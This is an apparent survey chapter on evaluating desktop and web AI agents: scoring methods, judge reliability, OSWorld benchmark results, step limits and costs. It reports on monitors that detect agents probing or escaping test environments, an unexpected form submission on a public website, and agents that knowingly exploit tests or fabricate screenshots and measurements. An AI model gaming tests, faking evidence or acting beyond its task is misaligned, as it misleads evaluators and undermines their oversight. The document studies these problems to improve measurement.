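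Approval also takes a lot of time. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0, or about 34,000 over the whole benchmark. If a tenth of them needed approval and each decision took ten seconds, a person would spend about nine and a half hours on them. The person also needs to see the screen, because a request to click at (412, 300) doesn't show whether the button there is "Search" or "Submit". After hundreds of harmless requests, people may start approving them without looking carefully.

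Evaluators can also watch the desktop live through VNC, but this makes it somewhat less isolated. Inspect's VNC server has no password and doesn't encrypt its traffic, so the UK AI Security Institute tells evaluators to accept connections only from the machine that hosts the container.

Automated monitoring is more practical for large numbers of runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the call before the harness runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier that checked only for these things might well have missed the Philadelphia tip, since filling in a form on a public website involves no escape and the task required internet access.

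Reviewing transcripts afterwards can find problems that live monitoring misses, but only after the harm is done, and the results depend on what the reviewers look for. For its September report, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. Anthropic found the less serious cases in the October report after it broadened its review to include them.

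According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the October report. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew about those cases. A better test would run the tools on transcripts with unintended actions that the developers haven't seen, and count both the unintended actions they miss and the harmless ones they block.

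## How a run is scored

A scorer can pass a run that failed (a false pass) or fail a run that succeeded (a false failure). How often each error occurs depends largely on what the scorer reads.

### Matching the final answer

The simplest scoring method compares only the agent's answer with a stored one. *WebArena* (2023) established this approach for web tasks, and *WebChoreArena* (2025) follows it with three types of match. An exact match requires identical text, a "must include" match accepts any answer that contains the target text, and a "fuzzy" match uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

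Exact matching is prone to rejecting correct answers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. WebArena's scorer rejects a full sentence ending with "Acadia National Park" because it accepts only the name. A "must include" match would accept the sentence, but it would also accept a list of every park in Maine.

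Some scorers reduce these errors by tidying up the text first. The one in *TimeWarp* (2026) ignores capitals and accents, treats "thirteen" as a number, and matches only whole words, so "10" doesn't match "100". Such a scorer costs little to run and always gives the same answer the same score. But the score doesn't show whether the agent found the answer, remembered it or guessed.

WebArena also includes impossible tasks, such as finding a shop's phone number when the site doesn't give one. The agent passes by reporting that there is no number, so an agent that gives up easily could do well on these tasks for the wrong reason.

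### Scripts that inspect the result

If the task is to change something, a script can check the result, for example by reading a saved file, a program's settings or an element on a web page. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides such scripts for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. In programs where this matters, its harness tries to save any open work before the checks. This keeps an agent from failing only because it forgot to save, but it also hides that mistake.

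People judged 120 completed runs. The scripts' verdicts matched theirs on 113, and the verdicts of a language model that read the trajectories matched on 95. This comparison somewhat favours the scripts, because the benchmark excludes tasks that scripts can't fully check, such as drawing a diagram in which an arrow visibly connects two boxes.

In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues found 76 errors in the scoring scripts and repaired 68 of them automatically. On the 120 runs, the repairs raised the scripts' agreement with people from 85% to 94%.

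Older benchmarks did worse. Lù and colleagues had experts judge 1,302 web runs from five benchmarks and compared their verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' own rules, which include answer matching and state checks. When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time (precision). But the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful (recall).

These errors can change the ranking of agents as well as their scores. On WebArena, GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL when the experts judged the runs (42.3% to 33.3%) but lower under the rules (25.6% to 29.5%).

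A script can also fail an agent for taking an unexpected route. WebArena Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, checks some tasks by looking for a particular request from the browser to the website. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested Baya, an agent that can use programming interfaces. Baya could create the requested forum post without sending that browser request, so the scorer would not have counted the post. The researchers built a scorer that checks the outcome instead.

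### Checkpoints and partial credit

A long task can end in many states between success and failure, so some scorers divide it into weighted checkpoints. Suppose an expense claim has four: the right amount (30%), the right order number (20%), the receipts attached (20%) and the claim submitted (30%). An agent that meets the first three but never submits the claim scores 70%, although the employee gets no money. With binary completion, it scores zero, the same as an agent that never opened the form.

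*OSWORLD 2.0* has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The scorer checks them all against the final state in no fixed order, so agents can take different routes. Scripts do most of the checking. Model judgement accounts for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of any task's score. The model judges things such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements or an email suits the situation, by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. The developers accepted each list only after testing it on correct results and on similar-looking wrong ones.

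They also tested the scoring as a whole. A coding agent wrote tests for each scorer, two people completed each task from start to finish, and several leading agents attempted it. The developers then looked for both kinds of error:

- **False passes:** if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the scorer checks only the points along the way, a driving route could earn credit.
- **False failures:** a rigid check can reject a correct document over a harmless difference in formatting. The developers loosened such checks where they could list the acceptable results, and otherwise made the instructions stricter or dropped the task.

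Partial scores can greatly overstate how close an agent is to completing its tasks. In the *OpenComputer* tests, GPT-5.4 passed an average of 88.4% of the checks but completed only 68.3% of the tasks. The gap is wider on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

### Scoring the steps along the way

Checks on the final state can still miss progress. An agent that fails just before saving a report may leave no file to check, however much of the work it did. *OSWorld-Pro*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), therefore scores the trajectory. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones.

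Human annotators provided 67,264 labels, recording which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Labeling took an annotator 5 to 20 hours per task, which is far too slow for testing every new model. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore serves as the judge, which costs about $250 for all 305 trajectories.

The judge got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising infeasible subgoals, but the benchmark uses human labels for those. An agent completes a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal, so a single error by the judge can make the verdict on the whole task wrong. If the errors were independent, the judge would get all nine or so subgoals right in about 57% of tasks. The errors probably cluster in a few difficult runs, which would make the real figure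 higher, but verdicts on whole tasks are still less reliable than 94.1% suggests.

Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The tasks are also harder, so stricter scoring can't be the only reason for the drop. They use an average of 3.45 programs instead of 1.34, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 77.7%, but the sampling error with 305 tasks is about ±5 points, which is too large to rank the two models.

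The labels are more useful for showing how agents work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions. Opus 5 gave up on infeasible subgoals after an average of 9.5 steps, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for 39.8. Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks advanced a subgoal, compared with 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's, so inaccurate clicking probably explains much of MiniMax's low score of 28.9%.

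### A model as judge

A language model can judge runs that have no scoring script. It usually reads the task, the agent's actions and some of the screenshots. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges, and none had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures.

The agent's own reasoning often misled the judges. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another judge reported that an agent had bought cereal when it had only put it in the cart.

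These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later judges have been stricter. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, describes WebJudge, a judge that selects the most relevant screenshots. On the WebArena runs, WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini had a precision of 81.2% and a recall of 58.0%, only slightly better than the official rules. It avoided many false passes but also rejected many successful runs.

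Microsoft researchers tried to improve on this with a judge they call the Universal Verifier. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe how it works:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run. Otherwise it tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the best few for each.
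3. It scores the criteria, trusting the screenshots over the agent's account.
4. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.
5. It gives a process score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted.

An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can earn full process credit and still fail on the outcome. Scoring the two separately makes live tests easier to interpret when websites block the agent. Rosset and colleagues found that models writing scoring criteria often invent requirements the task never stated, or write overlapping criteria that penalise one mistake several times. Fixing the criteria produced about half of the improvement in agreement with human judgments.

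The researchers compared the judges' outcome verdicts with human verdicts on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs:

| Judge | Model used | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

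The Universal Verifier gives by far the fewest false passes, but it still marks almost a third of the successful runs as failures. The last column is uncertain because the published figures imply that people judged fewer than 20 of the 106 runs successful.

The choice of judge can change a published score a lot. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored 62.0% with the benchmark's own judge and 48.6% with the Universal Verifier. The error rates in the table come from runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. They evidently don't apply to GPT-5's runs, since using them to correct the two scores moves them further apart, to about 46% for the benchmark's judge and 67% for the Universal Verifier.

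Judging desktop runs has similar problems. In *CUAAudit* (2026), Sumyk and Kosovan had five models judge runs on macOS, Windows and Linux from the instruction and the final state. The best models were accurate overall, but all five did worse in more complex environments, and even the best often disagreed with each other.

### Human review

Researchers usually test other scorers against human verdicts, but people sometimes disagree with each other. In Lù and colleagues' study, two annotators gave the same verdict on 89.3% of the runs they both judged. In the Online-Mind2Web comparison, the Universal Verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

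Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. An agent might book the right table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy, or report a price of $5.95 as $6. Rosset and colleagues treat both as acceptable unless the user has made clear that the detail matters. When they applied their guidelines to 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had judged successful, they rejected eight.

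People also miss things in long trajectories. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier found failures that the annotators had overlooked. That is probably true in many cases, but some annotators may have deferred to the verifier. An evaluator who wants independent human verdicts should collect them before showing annotators any automatic score.

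### How often a recorded failure is wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models judged every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | Runs checked | Successes wrongly rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
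| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) |

Another five runs were unclear, which leaves 122 genuine failures. OSWorld's scripts rejected valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks was to report the battery level of a machine without a battery. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents ran into CAPTCHA pages and search engines that no longer worked.

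Suppose an agent has a measured score of 60% and the same error rates apply to the other 40%. The corrected scores are:

```
counting rejected successes:  60% + (40% × 10.7%) = 64.3%
also dropping broken tasks:   64.3% ÷ (100% − 40% × 4.7%) = 65.5%
```

The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for wrongly rejected successes is wide, from 6.7% to 16.6%. That would put the first corrected score between 62.7% and 66.6%. The result also depends on the reviewers. On the 104 runs that all four judged, the share each considered wrongly scored or broken ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

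The assumption that the rates carry over is doubtful, especially for stronger agents. In the example, about 19 of every 1,000 tasks are broken, and these account for 4.7% of the 400 failures. If a better agent passed 900 of the tasks, the same 19 would make up almost a fifth of its failures. Broken tasks and faulty scripts can therefore matter more as agents get close to solving a benchmark.

The correction can also only raise the score, because Dong and colleagues didn't check any passes. If about 7% of the agent's passes were undeserved, removing them would cancel the 4.3-point gain. In Lù and colleagues' data, about 16% of the rules' passes were wrong, although wrongly rejected successes were around four times as common. Neither figure necessarily holds for a current desktop benchmark, so 64.3% is best treated as an illustration and not as the agent's true score.

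The audit also shows that a plain "fail" explains little about what went wrong. In 29.5% of the genuine failures, the main problem was the agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Only 13.9% of the failures came mainly from carrying out actions badly, such as clicking the wrong control or losing information between steps.

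### Passes the agent didn't earn

An agent can also pass without doing the task. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call this an unearned pass. Sometimes the scorer is too weak. For example, if a script checks only that a report exists, an agent that tried honestly but wrote a bad report will pass. In other cases, the agent knowingly exploits the test, perhaps by copying stored answers it has found. Luo and colleagues classify a pass as exploitation only if the trajectory shows how the agent exploited the test, that it did so knowingly, and that the exploit affected or was meant to affect the grade.

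The researchers audited 3,810 passing runs, mostly on coding and tool-use benchmarks, so their rates are weak evidence about desktop tasks. But their experience with repairs probably applies more widely. After they blocked one route to a hidden answer, the agent could sometimes still reach it another way. They therefore recommend rerunning agents on the repaired task and auditing the new passes, as well as checking that the old exploit no longer works.

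*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a score can change when the judge examines the agent's trajectory as well as the outcome, in tasks that combine a desktop with code tools. The judge is a model that can open the agent's files, screenshots and logs and run its own checks. It gives a run zero credit if it finds strong evidence of a prohibited shortcut, such as a faked screenshot or an invented measurement. The researchers had told the agents in advance that fabrication was forbidden and that they could skip part of a task if they were honest about it. GPT-5.5 scored 53.5% when the judge considered only the outcome, but 33.3% when it also examined the trajectory. Some of this drop may come from sloppy work rather than shortcuts, because the judge also scores how well the agent used its tools and followed instructions.

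As with the parcel page, the instructions determine what counts as a shortcut. An agent that sorts a spreadsheet with a script gets an unearned pass only if the task was to use the program's menus. A scorer that reads only the file can't detect which method the agent used.

### What screenshots leave out

Screenshots are often the best record of what an agent did. When Dong and colleagues removed them from the trajectories, their two model judges changed 12 and 13 of their 150 verdicts. The number of wrongly rejected successes found fell from 14 to 8 for one judge and from 10 to 6 for the other.

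A screenshot can look right when the result is wrong. Wei and colleagues describe agents that type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which can look almost the same on screen. An agent may also change a setting in a partly collapsed panel, or run a command whose error message has scrolled out of view. A script that reads the saved file or the program's state can catch these mistakes, but a judge that sees only the screen can't reliably detect them.

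The record may also omit events that happen between screenshots. If the harness takes one screenshot after a batch of four actions, it won't capture a warning that appeared after the second action and then disappeared. Judges that examine only some of the screenshots can miss more. An evaluator can avoid much of this by saving the final files and the program's state along with the trajectory, so a reviewer can later check details that nobody thought to look for during the run.

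## What desktop benchmark scores show

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, according to developers' figures collected by R&D World (2026), but it completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Both benchmarks give the agent a Linux desktop and check the results of its work. Task length probably explains most of the difference. A typical task takes a person about two minutes in OSWorld-Verified and more than an hour and a half in OSWorld 2.0.

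### OSWorld's scores since 2024

OSWorld has 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the mail program Thunderbird. In one task, the agent has to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. About a third of the tasks need more than one program. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lets evaluators leave out eight Google Drive tasks because network problems can stop them from starting properly. Many scores therefore cover only 361 tasks.

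When XLANG Lab released OSWorld in April 2024, the best agent passed 12.24% of the tasks and people passed 72.36%. The agent's score is weaker than it looks because the developers deliberately made about 8% of the tasks impossible, and an agent passes these by reporting that they can't be done. An agent that gave up on every task would have scored about 8%.

The human score of 72.36% came from college students, who took a median of two minutes per task. Some tasks took them 15 minutes, probably because they had to learn an unfamiliar program first. The score is best read as that of capable beginners, and someone who used these programs every day might do much better. The students also worked on the original tasks, before XLANG Lab made repairs in July 2025, so they might score higher on the current version.

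Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for agents that the benchmark's maintainers ran themselves. These Claude models all had 100 steps and one attempt per task, without an accessibility tree or a separate tool for running code:

| Date of result | Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
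| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Holo3 (80.4%) and Kimi K2.6 (73.1%) were the first models to beat the students' score under these conditions, both in April 2026. Anthropic reported 85.0% for Fable 5, which differs from the maintainers' result by fewer than four tasks.

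The highest score on the full leaderboard is 90.2%, from an agent by the company Intelligence Indeed in July 2026. The agent could also run code, so its score isn't directly comparable with those in the table. The software around the model can make a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside an agent from the company Pointer, which can also run code.

### Epoch AI's audit of the tasks

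Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, audited OSWorld when the best score was just under 70%. One reviewer examined and categorised every task, and a second checked a random sample. Most of the percentages below count only cases where the two reviewers agreed.

The reviewers found the tasks realistic but mostly simple, and usually a small part of a larger job. They used counts from *OSWorld-Human*, for which Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the fewest clicks, key presses and text entries each task needs. The median is six actions, enough to fill the background of an open picture with green in GIMP. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest tasks, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, needs 104.

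Many tasks require little use of the graphical interface. About 15%, such as force-quitting a frozen program, need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, it can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a short script without penalty. Epoch AI also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install packages for editing spreadsheets in a set-up without a code tool.

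This makes low and middling scores hard to interpret, because an agent could in principle reach 45% with little use of the mouse. It matters less for the highest scores, because an agent that passed all the tasks that need little mouse use would still have to pass about three quarters of the others to reach 86%. Fable 5's score is therefore good evidence that it can handle short tasks in a graphical interface.

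Comparisons over time are less reliable. The July 2025 repairs changed most of the task instructions, and XLANG Lab had changed another 10% by the time of the audit. These changes, like the new scoring scripts, may account for part of the rise in scores. About 10% of tasks also depend on live data from the internet. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the scorer looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so any redesign of the page would break the scorer.

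Some instructions are so vague that guessing what they mean is the hardest part. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. One reviewer thought the task was fatally ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer. Agents that work for people need to make sensible guesses, but this is a different skill from operating a computer. Epoch AI didn't estimate how many tasks are this vague, but it pointed out that the students passed 72%, so ambiguity can't have made more than 28% impossible.

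Finally, about 10% of the tasks have serious errors:

- The stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27.
- A car rental task gives only dates, but the scorer also requires pickup and return at noon.
- A user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big, and the scorer accepts any smaller zoom level, even an unreadable 10%.
- A task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify.

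The highest score an agent could achieve is unclear. If all of these errors made tasks impossible to pass, the limit would be not much above 90%, and the best agent would already have reached it. But some errors, such as the one involving the zoom level, make tasks easier, and the maintainers may have fixed others since the audit. The best agents are still probably close enough to the limit that further gains of a few points will be weak evidence of how well they use computers.

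### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that people take a median of about 1.6 hours on the benchmark's 108 tasks, 48 times the median for the original OSWorld, and that 69.6% of the tasks take more than an hour. Besides the expense claim described earlier, the tasks include rebuilding a metal bracket in a 3D design program from an engineering drawing, and editing a video by following a video tutorial. Research, education and creative work make up more than 40% of the benchmark.

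About 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. The developers also interviewed practitioners, but doing so on a large scale was too expensive. The tasks are much closer to real work than OSWorld's, although professionals might find some of them odd or incomplete.

The developers tested seven models in June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps. These are the main results:

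| Model | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps used per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 |
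| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 |

The best agent earned more than half of the available credit but finished only about one task in five. The two measures can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 with batching, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks. More reasoning effort mainly raised partial scores. On the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, a data company and partner in the benchmark, Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum effort, while its binary completion fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

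Reports often leave out which measure they use. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The table in the announcement labels this a partial score, but the main text doesn't. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reported that the model "scored 72.6%", which readers could take to mean that it completed almost three quarters of the tasks. OpenAI didn't publish Astra's binary completion rate. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher partial score, 77.9%, and completed 41.7% of the tasks, so Astra may well have completed fewer than half.

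The websites that track these results also use different measures. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because partial scores separate them better. Readers who want to know how often they could hand a whole job to an agent need binary completion. Partial scores are more useful for tracking progress on tasks that agents can't yet finish.

### The latest results

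Scores roughly doubled in the months after June, at least on binary completion. These are the highest results that developers reported for their own models and agents by late November:

| System | Partial score | Binary completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August tasks with extra repairs, average of five runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | Same as above |
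| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's own agent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% | Same as Claude Fable 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | Tasks that work offline, best effort setting |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not given | Tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not given | Tasks that work offline, best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August tasks |

The test conditions differ too much for the table to be used as a ranking. The Claude results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Anthropic used the August release of the tasks, added the benchmark authors' later fixes, and made further repairs to the set-up and scoring, which it reported to the authors. Anthropic warns that its results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases. OpenAI and Google used a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Google also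 reported the best of three runs, which tends to give a higher figure than the average.

Claude Opus 5's scores show how much these choices matter. Its partial score was 70.6% when Anthropic first tested it and 75.4% on the repaired tasks. The benchmark's developers got 70.2% on the offline subset. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists the model twice at maximum effort, with partial scores of 68.3% and 77.7% and binary completion of 31.4% and 44.3%, and gives no explanation for the difference. Neither binary figure corresponds to a whole number out of 108 tasks, so some tasks may be missing from both runs. The five partial scores span more than nine points, more than the gap between the first and seventh systems in the table.

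The ranking of Simular Sai and Muse Spark 1.3 also depends on the measure. Simular Sai is about six points ahead on partial score but almost four points behind on tasks completed. As of early December, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest models may do better than any of these figures.

### Why longer tasks are harder

In the June results, completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

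Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs an error. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is:

```
30 steps (average for OSWorld):                    0.99^30  = 74%
318 steps (Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, one action):   0.99^318 = 4%
```

The same agent would look fairly reliable on the first benchmark and nearly useless on the second. It would need to get 99.8% of its steps right to finish half of the 318-step tasks.

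In practice, agents can repair some of their errors, and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks, not 4%. But when the developers sorted the agents' activity into categories, error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of it for every model. Given how many tasks the agents failed, it is more likely that they didn't notice mistakes they could have fixed than that they made few such mistakes.

The exact figures for each length are uncertain because dividing 108 tasks into groups leaves few in each. If the longest group had 15 tasks, for example, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all of them about a fifth of the time. The overall trend is more convincing because it appeared in several models. However, it is based on the June models, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have since completed about twice as many tasks.

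A task's length only partly explains how hard it is for agents. The developers called a task easy for agents if five models' average partial score was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. The average probably includes weak models such as MiniMax M3, which would make the tasks look harder than they were for the best agents. Still, some short tasks clearly require things that are trivial for people but not for agents. On a hotel booking site, for example, the agent has to close a pop-up advert that keeps moving, and its clicks land where the close button used to be.

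### How the agents failed

Most of the failures in OSWorld 2.0 weren't caused by bad clicking or bad code. In one task, the agent has to fill in purchase orders according to a manager's rules in a team chat. While it works, new messages make an exception for one item, and later ones raise the budget and change the approved supplier. Agents often kept following the rules they had read first, so the final form was wrong even though they had carried out each action correctly.

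A similar problem occurs when information is missing. In a visa application, the financial certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000. The weaker agents submitted the application when they should have stopped to ask for more evidence.

Agents also lost information they had already found. In the expense claim, they read the rules for account codes and compared the receipts with the bank charges, but by the time they filled in the form, their working notes no longer contained some of the exact amounts. They then submitted the claim without checking the fields. Comparing the finished form with the receipts could have caught these mistakes, whatever their cause.

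In specialised programs, the agents' work often looked right but had errors that matter to a professional. They built a plausible metal bracket from an engineering drawing, but it had the wrong dimensions. In a video task, they worked from still frames, so they could copy what appeared on screen but not the length of the transitions.

The developers tagged each task with up to ten kinds of difficulty, such as conflicting information or precise visual work, to find out which ones cause failures. A low score on tasks with a certain tag doesn't prove that the difficulty caused the failures, because the agent may have failed before reaching it. So the developers also checked runs by three models to see whether each agent had reached the difficulty and failed because of it. The agents did worst when they had to work out facts that the instructions didn't state, keep track of many items, choose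 between conflicting sources, or adapt to changes during the task.

The developers also compared the models on different types of task. On the 45 tasks that need visual precision, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2%, compared with 43.9% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 led by 52.0% to 43.1% on tasks where the agent should ask the user a question, but there were only six of these, so the difference could easily be chance.

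### Step limits, batching and repeated attempts

An agent's score also depends on how many steps the harness allows. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 42.9% of tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Weaker models gained less from the extra steps. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31.2%, 43.9% and 41.4% at the same limits. It had presumably finished most of the tasks it could do by step 50, and the small drop at 100 is probably chance. A low step limit can therefore hide much of the difference between a strong agent and a weak one.

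Step limits also favour agents that batch their actions. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, GPT-5.5 always did this, while Claude models did so only if the evaluator turned on the option. These results compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 taking one action per step. The costs at 150 and 300 steps are the leaderboard's totals divided by 108 tasks:

| Step limit | GPT-5.5, partial score | Opus 4.7, partial score | GPT-5.5, cost per task | Opus 4.7, cost per task |
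|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 46.7% | 20.3% | $17.4 | $9.5 |
| 300 | 49.5% | 39.8% | $25.5 | $22.9 |
| 500 | 49.5% | 49.1% | $25.5 | $35.8 |

With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 seems to be more than twice as good as Opus 4.7, but with a limit of 500 the two are level. GPT-5.5 needed only 95 steps on average, so the lowest limit hardly affected it. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps when the limit allowed, so a limit of 150 stopped it in the middle of many tasks. The table doesn't isolate the effect of batching, since the models differ in other ways. GPT-5.5 also cost almost twice as much as Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, so limiting cost instead of steps would have produced a smaller gap.

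Comparing the same model with and without batching is fairer. At 500 steps, batching halved the steps Opus 4.7 needed and raised its binary completion from 13.9% to 18.2%, but its partial score stayed the same. For Opus 4.8, binary completion rose from 18.5% to 20.6% and the partial score from 49.3% to 54.8%. The gains in completion amount to about five tasks for Opus 4.7 and two for Opus 4.8, so batching mainly reduced the number of steps the agents needed and may not have made either much better at the work.

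The step limit can matter even when an agent batches its actions. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) includes the company's own agent, Navigator n2, which batches actions. Its partial score rose from 45.5% with a limit of 150 steps to 62.0% with 300 and 65.2% with 500. It was slightly behind GPT-5.5 at 150 steps and almost 16 points ahead at 500.

Some developers also let their agent try each task several times. Agent S3, from the company Simular, can make ten attempts and then choose the one that looks best. With GPT-5, it passed 62.6% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks with one attempt and 69.9% with ten. This is a legitimate way to improve results if the agent can work on copies, such as when editing a spreadsheet. It doesn't work for sending an email or booking a flight, because the first attempt already takes effect. Ten attempts also cost about ten times as much as one, so a ten-attempt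 score should have a label when it appears next to single-attempt scores.

### Cost and time

Testing agents on long desktop tasks is expensive. Opus 4.8 with batching cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, or about $7,800 for one run of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 cost $25.5 per task and MiniMax M3 cost $2.4.

The cost of an attempt doesn't show what it costs to get a finished task. Dividing the cost per attempt by the share of tasks completed gives a rough figure:

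| Agent | Cost per attempt | Binary completion | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | $72.4 | 20.6% | $351 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | $25.5 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | $33.6 | 18.2% | $185 |
| Simular Sai | $15.7 | 28.3% | $56 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.4 | 4.6% | $52 |

MiniMax M3 looks cheapest by this measure, but it finished only five tasks, and these were probably among the easiest. A company couldn't get the other 103 done by paying for more attempts. The figures also leave out the cost of having a person check which attempts succeeded. Simular reported its own cost and score. Its result is also newer than the others, so part of its advantage may come from better models.

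Models also used more and more tokens to reach higher scores. GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000 output tokens per task in June, Opus 4.7 with batching about 150,000, and Opus 4.8 about 224,000. Opus 4.8 used roughly 50% more tokens than Opus 4.7 but completed only about two percentage points more of the tasks.

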